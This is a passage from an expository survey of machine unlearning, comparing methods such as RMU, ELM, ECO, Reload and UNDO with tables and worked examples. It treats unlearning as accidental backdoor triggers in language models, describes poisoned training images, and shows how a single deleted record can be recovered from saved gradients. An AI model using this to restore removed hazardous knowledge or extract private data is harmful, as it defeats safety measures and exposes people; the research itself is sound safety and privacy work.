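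Judged by the model's answers, RMU can work well. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 30.5 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, fell only from 58.5 to 57.5 per cent. But RMU can put the boundary between forgotten and retained text in the wrong place. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to remove law from the same model while trying to keep jurisprudence. Accuracy fell from 45.0 to 27.8 per cent on law and from 74.1 to 37.0 per cent on jurisprudence.

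### Forget words as triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that unlearning does much the same thing by accident. The forget set takes the place of the poisoned examples, its characteristic words become the triggers, and the random vector is the response they set off. The training does little to stop the model from reacting to these words in harmless contexts too.

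The test used ordinary MMLU questions with one of the wrong answers replaced by "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out in most of them. After unlearning, it did much worse. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the methods, and the last column shows the effect of a remedy that adds random noise during training.

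| Method | Ordinary questions | With "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer | The same, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO, retaining with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO, retaining with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| DPO, retaining with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of the random vector to each example. MSE and KL both penalise changes on the retain set. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the unwanted answer. With DPO, a single irrelevant term was enough to make the model guess.

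Dang and colleagues also varied $c$, the length of RMU's random vector. A longer vector makes the model respond more strongly to the trigger, so a forget word in an ordinary question should do more harm. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as $c$ increased.

The results are good evidence that these models still react to the forget set's vocabulary. They don't show whether the models react to particular words or to a topic, because the main test used a single term that also names a topic. They also don't establish that the unwanted knowledge is still there, although Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. A model could have lost everything it knew about viruses and still break down whenever "SARS-CoV-2" appeared. Testing whether the knowledge survives requires trying to recover it.

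### Noise as a remedy, and how far the reading extends

In the remedy, called random noise augmentation, the developer adds a little random noise to the frozen copy's activations on retain text and trains the model to match these noisy targets. This should make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by a stray forget word. The noise has to be moderate, because large amounts made accuracy on the altered questions fall again.

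Dang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the chance that, in the model trained with noise, a forget word no longer increases the error:

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf g^{\text{per}}\|}{\|\mathbf g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

The disturbance from the forget word has variance $\eta$, and the noise added in training has variance $\nu$. The gradients $\mathbf g^{\text{per}}$ and $\mathbf g$ measure how sensitive the model's error is to its activations with and without the forget word, respectively. If the variances are equal and the gradients are the same size, the chance is about 35 per cent. The formula never gives more than 50 per cent, however much noise the developer adds. The guarantee is weak, and its derivation assumes that the disturbance is small and random with mean zero. In the experiments, some methods recovered almost completely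 and others only slightly.

Training with noise doesn't remove the recogniser from the model. RMU's accuracy on WMDP rose only from 28.2 to 29.8 per cent, so the model still failed on questions about dangerous subjects, as intended, though a single word was less likely to make it fail. The models trained with noise also relearned the removed knowledge faster, which fits the view of Dang and colleagues that the remedy makes the trigger less precise but leaves the forgetting mechanism unchanged.

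They argue that the trigger reading covers preference methods such as NPO as well as RMU. Suppose $\ell$ is the model's error on forget text when the activation is $\mathbf z$, and small random noise $\mathbf v$ with variance $\mu$ disturbs that activation. Then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf v}\big[\ell(\mathbf z+\mathbf v)\big]\approx \ell(\mathbf z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_{\mathbf z}\,\ell\big)$$

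The last term measures how steeply the error curves upwards around $\mathbf z$. Dang and colleagues assume it's positive, so noise raises the error. Since NPO raises the error directly, they infer that it acts on the activations like noise. This inference is weak, because many changes unlike noise also raise the error. The accuracies in the table are better evidence, because the forget word mostly reduced accuracy more for the preference methods than for RMU. The separate cluster of forgotten TOFU authors supports the same conclusion for gradient ascent.

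In these methods, the recogniser starts outside the model, and training builds a rough version of it into the weights. The weights gain a boundary, which needn't contain the facts but could still reveal something about a removal request. If a company used such a method on the man's posts, somebody might add various usernames to harmless questions and notice that his made the answers worse. They would learn that the company had tried to remove something about him, though not what his diagnoses were.

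### Using the model's own judgement

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) uses the model itself to determine how each word should change. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) builds on a language model's ability to classify text by comparing how probable it is after different introductions. If a passage is much more probable after "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after an introduction describing a novice, the model in effect classifies it as expert writing.

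ELM still needs a forget set, which for WMDP biology contained 5,000 short texts. At every position in those texts, the original model computes the probability of each possible next token three times: with no introduction, with the expert one, $c_-$, and with the novice one, $c_+$. The training target is

$$P^{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \propto\ P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

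where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ now sets the strength of the change. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. After the expert introduction the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice one they are 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta=1$, the term's score becomes 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word's becomes 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are about 0.09 and 0.91. A word that experts and novices use equally often keeps its score, which avoids gradient ascent's habit of punishing "was born in".

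The developer then trains a small set of additional weights (low-rank adapters) until the model's predictions match the target. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged. For smaller models, the developer adds a third loss on text generated from the target distribution, because otherwise these models tend to produce gibberish about the erased subject.

On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent and on the computer security questions from 44.3 to 27.2. MMLU fell from 58.5 to 56.6. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random values, accuracy fell only to 57.9 per cent on biology but still fell to 28.7 on computer security, and the model's output became incoherent. The target derived from the model was therefore essential for removing the biology knowledge but made little difference to the computer security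 scores.

Whether the judgement survives the training depends on how fine-grained it is. Someone who knows no virology can still see that a question is about viruses, and a successfully unlearned model could do the same. Telling an expert's next word from a novice's is much harder and requires the knowledge itself. If the unlearned model could still do that reliably, anyone could use it to build the expert's answer word by word.

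The coarse judgement probably survives in some form. Gandikota and colleagues found that forget text still produces unusual activations in the early layers of an ELM model. The activations return to normal in the middle layers, whereas in an RMU model they stay unusual throughout. In one sample, the ELM model answered a question about two families of viruses with a vague remark and then "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". This is only one sample, but it's hard to see how the model could produce that reply without recognising the subject.

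Other evidence also suggests that the fine judgement has weakened. Simple classifiers, trained on the model's activations at each layer to answer the WMDP questions, did little better than chance. The ELM models also mostly failed the multiple-choice questions, which test recognition because the model only has to pick out the right answer. The larger models failed less completely, with Llama-3-70B still scoring 33.7 per cent on biology. But these results come from ordinary prompts and simple classifiers. The main experiments don't test the judgement directly, which would mean giving the erased model the expert and novice introductions again and measuring whether its predictions still differed between them.

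Ren and colleagues point out that training adapters leaves the original weights frozen, so it can't erase the knowledge they hold. If the developer publishes the adapters as a separate file, anyone can restore the old model by leaving them out. Merging the adapters into the original weights before release would prevent this, but it wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone.

### A classifier in front of the model

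Some methods keep a recogniser permanently and leave the language model unchanged. For ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), Liu and colleagues train a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the language model, to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the unwanted subject. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a program corrupts the prompt before the language model processes it. The model processes other prompts as written.

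The corruption acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. ECO alters only the first number in each list, for example by adding noise or setting it to zero. The developer could more simply return a fixed refusal, but a model that had never seen the data probably wouldn't reply that way, and Liu and colleagues want the output to resemble such a model's. They tune the strength of the corruption, $s$, by trying a slightly larger and a slightly smaller value:

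$$s_{k+1}=s_k-\lambda\,\frac{d(s_k+\mu)-d(s_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the score with corrupted prompts and the estimated score of a retrained model, $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\lambda$ is the step size. For example, if the current strength is 4, and the gap is 0.30 at 4.1 and 0.34 at 3.9, a step size of 1 moves the strength to 4.2. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals. Liu and colleagues tuned the strength on Zephyr-7B and used the same value for 100 models, the largest with 236 billion parameters.

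ECO reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 24.7 per cent without lowering its MMLU score. It also separated law from jurisprudence, which RMU had failed to do. Accuracy on law fell to 24.5 per cent, while accuracy on jurisprudence stayed at 74.1 per cent. A separate classifier can have a sharper boundary than one trained into the weights of a general-purpose model, and the classifier's mistakes don't damage anything else.

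The drawback is that the recogniser has to remain for as long as the system runs. For people and copyrighted works, Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on the entire forget set. To stop a model from reciting the first Harry Potter book, they bought the ebook and extracted its whole text to train the classifier. They could delete the text after training, but the classifier keeps some information about it, and the language model keeps everything it had before. They say they aim only at "weak unlearning", which concerns outputs, and they assume that users have no access to the weights.

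### A nearly perfect score with unchanged weights

On TOFU, ECO appears to have almost solved the problem. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, compare several methods on the task of forgetting two of the 200 authors, in the same paper that introduces their own method, Reload. The original model has a forget quality of 0.003. Gradient ascent reaches 0.007, a version of NPO reaches 0.58 at the cost of 0.136 in utility, and Reload reaches 0.40. ECO reaches 0.99 with no change in utility. (Newatia and colleagues reused some earlier results, apparently including ECO's, so this may not be an independent replication.)

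But the model's weights are the same for both scores, 0.003 and 0.99. Someone who obtained the model without the classifier would have the original, with its knowledge of both authors intact, just as the program that prints 3 still stores 5. The score changed because forget quality depends only on the probabilities the whole system gives to right and wrong answers.

On TOFU, the classifier never misclassified an ordinary question as one about a forgotten author. Every ordinary question therefore went to the original model unaltered, so the utility score could not change. A real deployment would be harder, since people can ask about someone indirectly and the classifier would have to recognise questions unlike those in its training data.

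The score of 0.99 is also less precise than it looks, because it is based on only 40 questions about two authors. With 40 truth ratios from each model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind the score usually can't detect a difference at the 5 per cent level unless the two cumulative distributions are about 30 percentage points apart somewhere. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 99 per cent of the material.

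Forget quality is therefore a reasonable measure for a company that only needs to suppress knowledge, but not for one that releases its model's weights or has to erase someone's data from them.

### Other recognisers that stay in use

A retained recogniser can also work on the model's activations. In one method that Ren and colleagues describe, the developer looks for sparse-autoencoder features that are often active on forget text but not on retain text. When the model runs, a program sets those features to a negative value, $-C$, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. The developer can replace the forget set with a list of feature numbers, but has to keep the autoencoder, and the knowledge remains in the weights. The detector can also respond to something other than the target knowledge, like the one for hazardous computer security knowledge that seemed to respond partly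 to style.

Gated representation unlearning puts a small detector of this kind inside the model. It changes an activation $h$ to

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+g(h)\,\phi(h)$$

where $\phi$ is a learned correction that disrupts the unwanted answer and $g$ is a gate with a value between 0 and 1. On ordinary text the gate might be 0.01, so the model applies only 1 per cent of the correction. On forget text it should be close to 1. The trigger that Dang and colleagues found as a side effect of RMU is here a deliberate and visible part of the design. A developer can inspect the gate, adjust it or measure its errors, which is much harder when the trigger is spread through the weights.

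Other methods keep far more than a boundary. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, the developer trains an assistant model to memorise the forget set and to forget everything else. The system then subtracts the assistant's scores for each possible next token from the main model's:

$$l_{\text{new}}=l_{\text{main}}-a\,l_{\text{assistant}}$$

Suppose the main model gives the correct private answer a score of 8 and a wrong one a score of 5, while the assistant gives them 6 and 1. With $a=1$, the new scores are 2 and 4, so the system ranks the wrong answer first. The method works only because the assistant has learned the private answer and little else. On other subjects its scores are nearly equal, so subtracting them barely changes the order.

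Retrieval-based unlearning keeps the original text. The forget set goes into a searchable database, and when a prompt matches something in it, the system adds an instruction to keep the matching text confidential. To handle later requests, the company only has to add more text to the database. But if the man asked for his posts to be removed, the company would then hold them in readable form as well as in the weights. For these two methods the argument's conclusion is literally true, since the system keeps the information it is supposed to have removed and would stop working without it.

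A fixed name filter needs to recognise much less. In December 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a few other names. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The abrupt stops suggested that a program outside the model was checking its output against a list of names.

A list like this contains almost nothing about the people on it, and it also affects anyone who shares a listed name. It doesn't stop a model from discussing someone without naming them. Users could also find the blocked names by asking ChatGPT to write them, so the filter drew attention to people who may have wanted less attention.

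### Whether removal has to find the right weights

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU work without finding where in the weights a fact is stored. Some researchers try to find the location first so that they can change only the relevant weights. This adds a second kind of recognition to the task, because identifying the weights that encode a fact is different from identifying the fact in documents.

Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that unlearning depends heavily on which parts of a model are changed. They distinguish the parts that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. They report that unlearning held up better when they changed the lookup parts, both when questions were reworded and when somebody tried to retrain the model on the removed facts. Changing parts chosen only because removing them altered the output didn't give the same benefit.

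Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, question whether there is a right location to change. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of this line of work, controlled experiments found that changing randomly selected regions of a model could be just as effective for unlearning as changing the regions chosen by a localisation method. If so, no fixed set of weights has to change, and a localised method's success is poor evidence that it found where the knowledge was.

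The two findings may be compatible, because there are more ways to stop a model from giving an answer than to remove the answer from it. Suppose a model stores the weights 5 and 1 and prints their product. Changing either weight to 0 makes it print 0, so the two edits look equally good from the output. But if the developer changed the 1, anyone who restores it will make the model print 5 again. Changing the 5 removes the number from the model, so anyone who wants it back has to get it from somewhere else.

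On this view, random regions can do well on ordinary tests because a large model offers many places to interrupt an answer. The choice of region should matter more when somebody tries to undo the interruption, and Guo and colleagues report the largest differences there. Gandikota and colleagues also found that ELM's adapters worked best in the early layers, so location matters somewhat even when methods are judged by outputs and side effects. A developer who wants only suppression can probably do without a map of the weights. A map might help with removal, but the developer would first need evidence that the localisation method has found the 5 and not the 1.

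## Removal without access to the forget set

Gradient ascent, RMU and most other unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep someone's data after he asks for its deletion. Newatia and colleagues point out that this can last months, because unlearning is expensive and companies often process deletion requests in batches. Until then, thieves can steal the data from the company's database. Several methods avoid this by never using the forget set. Most of them still identify what they remove in some other way, so they are not counterexamples to the premise that selective removal must pick out its target.

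### Training on the retained data alone

The simplest of these methods is to keep training the model on the retain set. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so the model might forget the deleted data.

Continued training on the retained data works for the model that is just the mean of 2, 4 and 9. Training on the 2 and the 4 moves its single weight from 5 to 3, which is the mean of the retained numbers. The weight moves because it can't fit all three numbers, and 5 was a compromise between them. But a large network has enough weights to fit its training examples without much compromise. In the extreme case, a model might have a separate weight for each of three photographs, and training on two of them would leave the third weight unchanged. Real networks share weights between examples, but if the model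 already fits the retained examples well, further training on them changes it very little.

Newatia and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. They chose a random 10 per cent of the training pictures for the classifier to forget, then trained it further on only the rest. It still labelled about 91 per cent of the chosen pictures correctly. A classifier retrained without those pictures labelled 74.9 per cent of them correctly, since it could recognise many from similar pictures. The original classifier had therefore kept most of its advantage on pictures it had once seen.

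Another method, EU-k, resets the last few layers of the network to random values and trains only those layers on the retained pictures. The result was about 93 per cent. The new layers were never trained on the deleted pictures, so the earlier layers must have kept enough information about them for the new ones to label them unusually well.

### How Reload works

Something therefore has to direct the change towards the target. Newatia and colleagues accept this and write that "we cannot unlearn from nothing". In their definition of partially blind unlearning, the procedure receives the trained model, the retain set and some information saved from the original training. They require that individual deleted records be difficult in practice to recover from this information.

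Their own method, Reload, saves a gradient. At the end of training, the company adds up the gradients of the error on every training example and stores the total, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(D)$, which has one number for each weight in the model. When someone asks for deletion, the company can erase their data immediately and run the following steps later.

1. **Subtraction.** A program computes the gradient on the retain set, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)$, and subtracts it from the saved one. The total is a sum over examples, so the difference is exactly the gradient on the deleted data:

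$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

2. **Ascent.** The program takes one step that increases the error on the deleted data, where $\theta^*$ are the trained weights and $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\theta'=\theta^*+\eta\,\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)\big)$$

3. **Resetting.** For each weight $\theta_k$, the program computes a "knowledge value", with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. It resets the weights with the lowest values, for example by replacing them with random numbers:

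$$KV_k=\frac{\big|\nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D_r)\big|+\epsilon}{\big|\nabla_k\mathcal{L}(D)\big|+\epsilon}$$

4. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on the retain set until its error stops falling, which repairs the damage from the earlier steps.

Suppose one weight has a total gradient of 4 and a retained gradient of 3.9, while another has a total gradient of 2 and a retained gradient of −1. Their knowledge values are about 0.1/4 = 0.025 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the program resets the first weight before the second. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient on the deleted data means the weight is already well adjusted to that data.

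However, a weight unrelated to the deleted data also has a small gradient on that data, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. SalUn, which uses the forget set, does nearly the opposite by changing the weights to which the error on that set is most sensitive. Reload may therefore reset many weights barely related to the target and rely on the fine-tuning to restore them.

### The gradient calculation with three numbers

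The example of the mean shows that the subtraction identifies the target. Suppose the error on a number $x$ is half its squared distance from the weight $w$, so its gradient is $w-x$. At the trained weight of 5, the gradients for 2, 4 and 9 are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to 0. The company saves this total and later erases the 9.

The gradients of the two retained numbers add up to 4. Subtracting this from the saved 0 gives −4, which is the gradient of the deleted number. Anyone who knows that the weight was 5 can solve $5-x=-4$ and recover the 9. An ascent step of size 0.5 then gives

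$$5+0.5\times(-4)=3$$

which is the retrained answer. The same step size also works for the other deletions, giving 6.5 without the 2 and 5.5 without the 4, because 0.5 is one divided by the number of retained records.

Reload never reads the forget set, but it reconstructs a description of it detailed enough to compute the right correction. Otherwise it couldn't produce different results for different requests. The identifying information comes from comparing information about the full training set with the retained data. In this example, the saved gradient contributes almost nothing, since it is 0 for any model that has reached its lowest possible error.

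The example also shows that when the saved total is 0, an ascent step on the deleted data is the same as a descent step on the retained data, which is ordinary training on the retain set. A real network's total is rarely exactly 0, but if it is close, most of the difference between Reload and retain-only training must come from resetting weights.

A test on photographs of house numbers fits this explanation. Newatia and colleagues removed every 8 from a classifier's training data and examined the classifier after each step of Reload. After the ascent step, "8" was still the most probable label for a picture of an 8. The top label changed to "2" only after the reset, and after fine-tuning the classifier no longer labelled any picture as an 8.

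### Results on images and invented authors

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's accuracy on the deleted pictures and a retrained classifier's. In both tests, Newatia and colleagues deleted a random 10 per cent of the training pictures from a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Method | Uses the deleted pictures | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | yes | 18.77 | 3.86 |
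| SalUn | yes | 13.14 | 3.68 |
| EU-k | no | 17.93 | 3.83 |
| Training on retained pictures alone | no | 16.46 | 1.45 |
| Reload | no | 0.30 | 1.83 |

On CIFAR-100, Reload came by far the closest to matching retraining, and took about 12 per cent as long as retraining did. Under a membership inference attack, in which a program guesses whether a picture was in the training data, Reload's result was within 0.01 of the retrained classifier's, while gradient ascent's differed by 0.21.

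On CIFAR-10, training on the retained pictures alone did slightly better than Reload. But CIFAR-10 is a less demanding test. The retrained classifier labels 94.4 per cent of the deleted pictures correctly, so even a classifier that had forgotten nothing could be at most 5.6 points too accurate, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-100. Reload also did less well when Newatia and colleagues deleted 30 per cent of CIFAR-100 from a different network, VGG16, with a gap of 8.94 points against 3.28 for SalUn.

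The saved gradient is as large as the model. Storing each number with 16 bits instead of 32 halved the space without affecting the results. The company also has to recompute this gradient after any substantial further training, because gradients depend on the current weights, and doing so requires all the data the model has trained on. Reload is therefore of no use to a company that has already thrown away its training data.

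For language models, both the total gradient and the retain set are too large, so Newatia and colleagues use a different version of Reload. Someone writes prompts about the target, such as "Who is Harry Potter?", and the model answers them. A second language model turns each answer into a new prompt meant to elicit more, and the program takes its ascent step on the resulting text. It then resets some weights and fine-tunes the model on a small sample of retained text. This version requires identifying the target, because someone has to name it and the model's own answers serve as the forget set. Newatia and colleagues concede that it offers weaker privacy because the prompts reveal which concept the company is removing.

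On TOFU, this version worked when the target was two of the 200 invented authors. Besides reaching a forget quality of 0.40, it raised utility by 0.07. With 10 and 20 authors, forget quality was higher still, at 0.55 and 0.70, but utility fell by 0.29 and 0.34. (Gradient ascent, which made the model useless at these sizes, lowered it by 0.63.)

Newatia and colleagues suggest that Reload needs at least as many retained examples as prompts about the target, and their computers limited them to 195 retained examples. When the target was 10 authors, they had 193 for 200 questions. But a shortage of seven seems too small to explain such a large loss, so the method may instead work poorly on larger targets.

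### Corrective unlearning

A company may also have to remove bad data when it has found only part of it. Shashwat Goel and colleagues introduced this problem in 2024 as corrective unlearning. If $D_m$ is all the corrupted training data and $D_f$ is the part that somebody has identified, the difficulty depends on the fraction

$$\gamma=\frac{|D_f|}{|D_m|},\qquad D_f\subseteq D_m$$

The aim is to match a model trained without any of $D_m$. Retraining without $D_f$ is no longer the right standard, because the new model would still learn from the corrupted examples that nobody found. According to Newatia and colleagues, existing methods deteriorate quickly when $\gamma$ is below 0.8.

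In one experiment with Reload, researchers added a small pattern to 100 pictures in CIFAR-10, which taught the classifier to make mistakes when it encountered the pattern. Reload restored high accuracy on the poisoned pictures even when only ten of them had been identified and the other 90 remained in the retain set. In this case, Reload removed the influence of examples that had not been identified as corrupted.

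This is consistent with the premise because the ten identified pictures contain the same pattern as the other 90 and so work as a sample of the target. But it shows that the recogniser can be incomplete when the unwanted examples share a feature. The method would help much less with the man's forum posts, since ten posts about one illness wouldn't identify a post about another.

The removal was also fairly crude. For this experiment, Reload reset about 40 per cent of the weights, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 7.8 percentage points. In the corresponding CIFAR-100 experiment it fell by 13.2 points, while most other methods stayed within about a point of the original accuracy. In a variant where the company repairs the identified pictures and returns them to the training data, Reload left the CIFAR-100 classifier about 1 per cent accurate, no better than guessing among 100 categories.

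### What a saved gradient reveals about one record

Newatia and colleagues argue that a saved gradient is safer to keep than the record it replaces, though they don't claim that recovering the record is impossible. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, but the methods either require knowing how many examples a gradient covers or assume that no two of them have the same label. The reconstructed pictures are also usually unrecognisable.

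This is a good argument about the saved total, which may cover tens of thousands of records, but it doesn't apply when only one record is deleted. Reload's first step subtracts the gradient of the retained records from that total, which leaves the gradient of the deleted record alone. The company knows that it deleted only one record, and there is no second deleted record that could have the same label, so neither obstacle remains.

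In a simple network, recovery can then be exact. Suppose the first layer multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the results and adds a constant $b$. For a single record, the gradient for each weight is $\delta x_j$, and the gradient for the constant is $\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_j}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial b}=\frac{\delta x_j}{\delta}=x_j$$

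If the record describes a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140, and $\delta$ is 0.1, the three gradients are 6.2, 14 and 0.1. Anyone who has them can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's age and blood pressure.

Image classifiers are harder to invert, because their first layers apply the same weights at many positions in a picture and add up the gradients. Rounding errors and random changes to the pictures during training may also make the difference less exact. If the company deletes many records together, it obtains only their combined gradient. In the example with three numbers, deleting both the 4 and the 9 reveals only their sum, 13.

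So the argument is strongest for large batches and weakest for the single request that Reload was meant to let a company honour immediately. A thief would still need the old weights, the saved gradient and the whole retain set, which is more than he would need if the record were in the database. But the company must store all three until unlearning is finished. It can and should destroy the old weights and the saved gradient afterwards, for the same reason that it should destroy a forget set.

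### Prototypes in place of photographs

Another approach is to store a summary of each person before anyone asks for deletion. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that predict attributes such as age group from photographs of people. The trained model turns each photograph into a list of numbers. A program then combines each person's lists into a single "prototype" and stores it in a memory outside the model, under that person's identifier.

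When the model processes a photograph, it retrieves a blend of the stored prototypes in which those most like the photograph have the most weight:

$$\xi_{\text{new}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta X^{\mathsf T}\xi\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the list of numbers for the photograph, and the columns of $X$ are the prototypes. Softmax turns the similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger $\beta$ gives the closest match more weight. Suppose two people have the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a photograph gives (0.9, 0.1), and $\beta$ is 5. The weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02, so the model retrieves almost exactly the first person's prototype. If the company deletes that prototype, the model retrieves (0, 1), the other person's prototype, for the same photograph.

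Deleting a prototype requires only the person's identifier, but the model's weights may still contain information about that person. Fan and colleagues therefore adjust the model afterwards, using retained data and one additional photograph of the person. They report handling requests up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time to prepare the prototypes. They do not claim to guarantee complete removal.

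"Data-absent" here means only that the company adjusts the model without returning to the person's original photographs. The method still uses an identifier, a prototype and a new photograph of the person to be forgotten. The company keeps prototypes for everyone to make deletion easier for the few people who ask. Fan and colleagues rightly treat the prototypes as privacy-sensitive. The memory works only if a photograph of someone tends to match that person's prototype, so a thief who stole the prototypes and the model could probably use them to recognise people.

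### Specifying what to keep

Reload and the prototype memory still start from a request about somebody in particular. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different approach in 2023 called passive forgetting, in which the developer specifies what a model should keep and lets everything else fade. Nobody has to list the dangerous subjects, which could be a great advantage if nobody can foresee them all. (*Exclusive Unlearning* follows the same principle.)

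A list of what to keep can identify the target by exclusion. If a set contains 2, 4 and 9, an instruction to keep the 2 and the 4 singles out the 9, though someone who sees only the instruction can't learn the 9's value from it. This works only if the list is complete. For a language model that must forget one man's posts, a complete list would have to cover the rest of the training set, and somebody would have to find the posts before writing it.

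A developer could write a shorter list by naming subjects to keep instead of documents. For example, a hospital might ask for a model that keeps only English and medicine. Keeping only those subjects would remove most knowledge of computer security without anyone having to identify a particular target or describe an attack. It wouldn't reliably remove the man's posts, because they are written in English and concern his diagnoses. A general list therefore suits a developer who wants a narrow model, but not one who wants to remove a single thing and spare everything similar.

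Training on the listed material may also leave unlisted knowledge in place, as it did with the deleted CIFAR-100 pictures, so removal requires something that damages that knowledge.

### Noising and distillation

One way to do this is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated whether unwanted abilities pass from teacher to student in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

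They first trained a small language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The aim was to remove its knowledge of Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained both the original bilingual model and a randomly initialized model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages.

The formerly bilingual model and the one that started from random weights both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues trained them again on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the other learned it at about the oracle's speed. A similar experiment, in which the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division, had the same result. So two models can produce nearly identical outputs even though only one of them still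 has the unwanted knowledge. The CIFAR-100 results for Reload compare only the outputs of the unlearned and retrained classifiers, so they don't establish that Reload removed the knowledge.

A developer who already had an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a teacher that had been through ordinary unlearning, using a forget set of either Korean text or multiplication and division problems. The method therefore needs a forget set to produce the teacher. Only its later steps work without one, when the student learns from unlabelled, unsorted text.

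The experiments used three unlearning methods on the teacher, including RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text. The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. Students did worse when unlearning had worked poorly on their teachers. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher scored 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on the unwanted problems, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning.

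Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student begins as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 2 whose noise value is 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.83. Most of that change comes from shrinking the old weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can also work. The damaged copy then trains to imitate the teacher until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the abilities to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

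More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the repair took more compute. In the Korean test, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, or about 200,000 of the two billion tokens in the language test, whereas filtering before training requires sorting all of it.

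The results were weaker for an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and computer security harder to restore, but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent, and some other methods balanced removal and damage about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015 per cent of the amount of text used to train the original model.

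The student may still learn to recognise the target. A MaxEnt teacher gives nearly uniform predictions on Korean and ordinary ones on English, so a student that imitates it on both has to tell the languages apart. It needs to know only the Korean alphabet to do this, so it may learn to separate the languages without learning Korean itself, which is close to the goal of removal.

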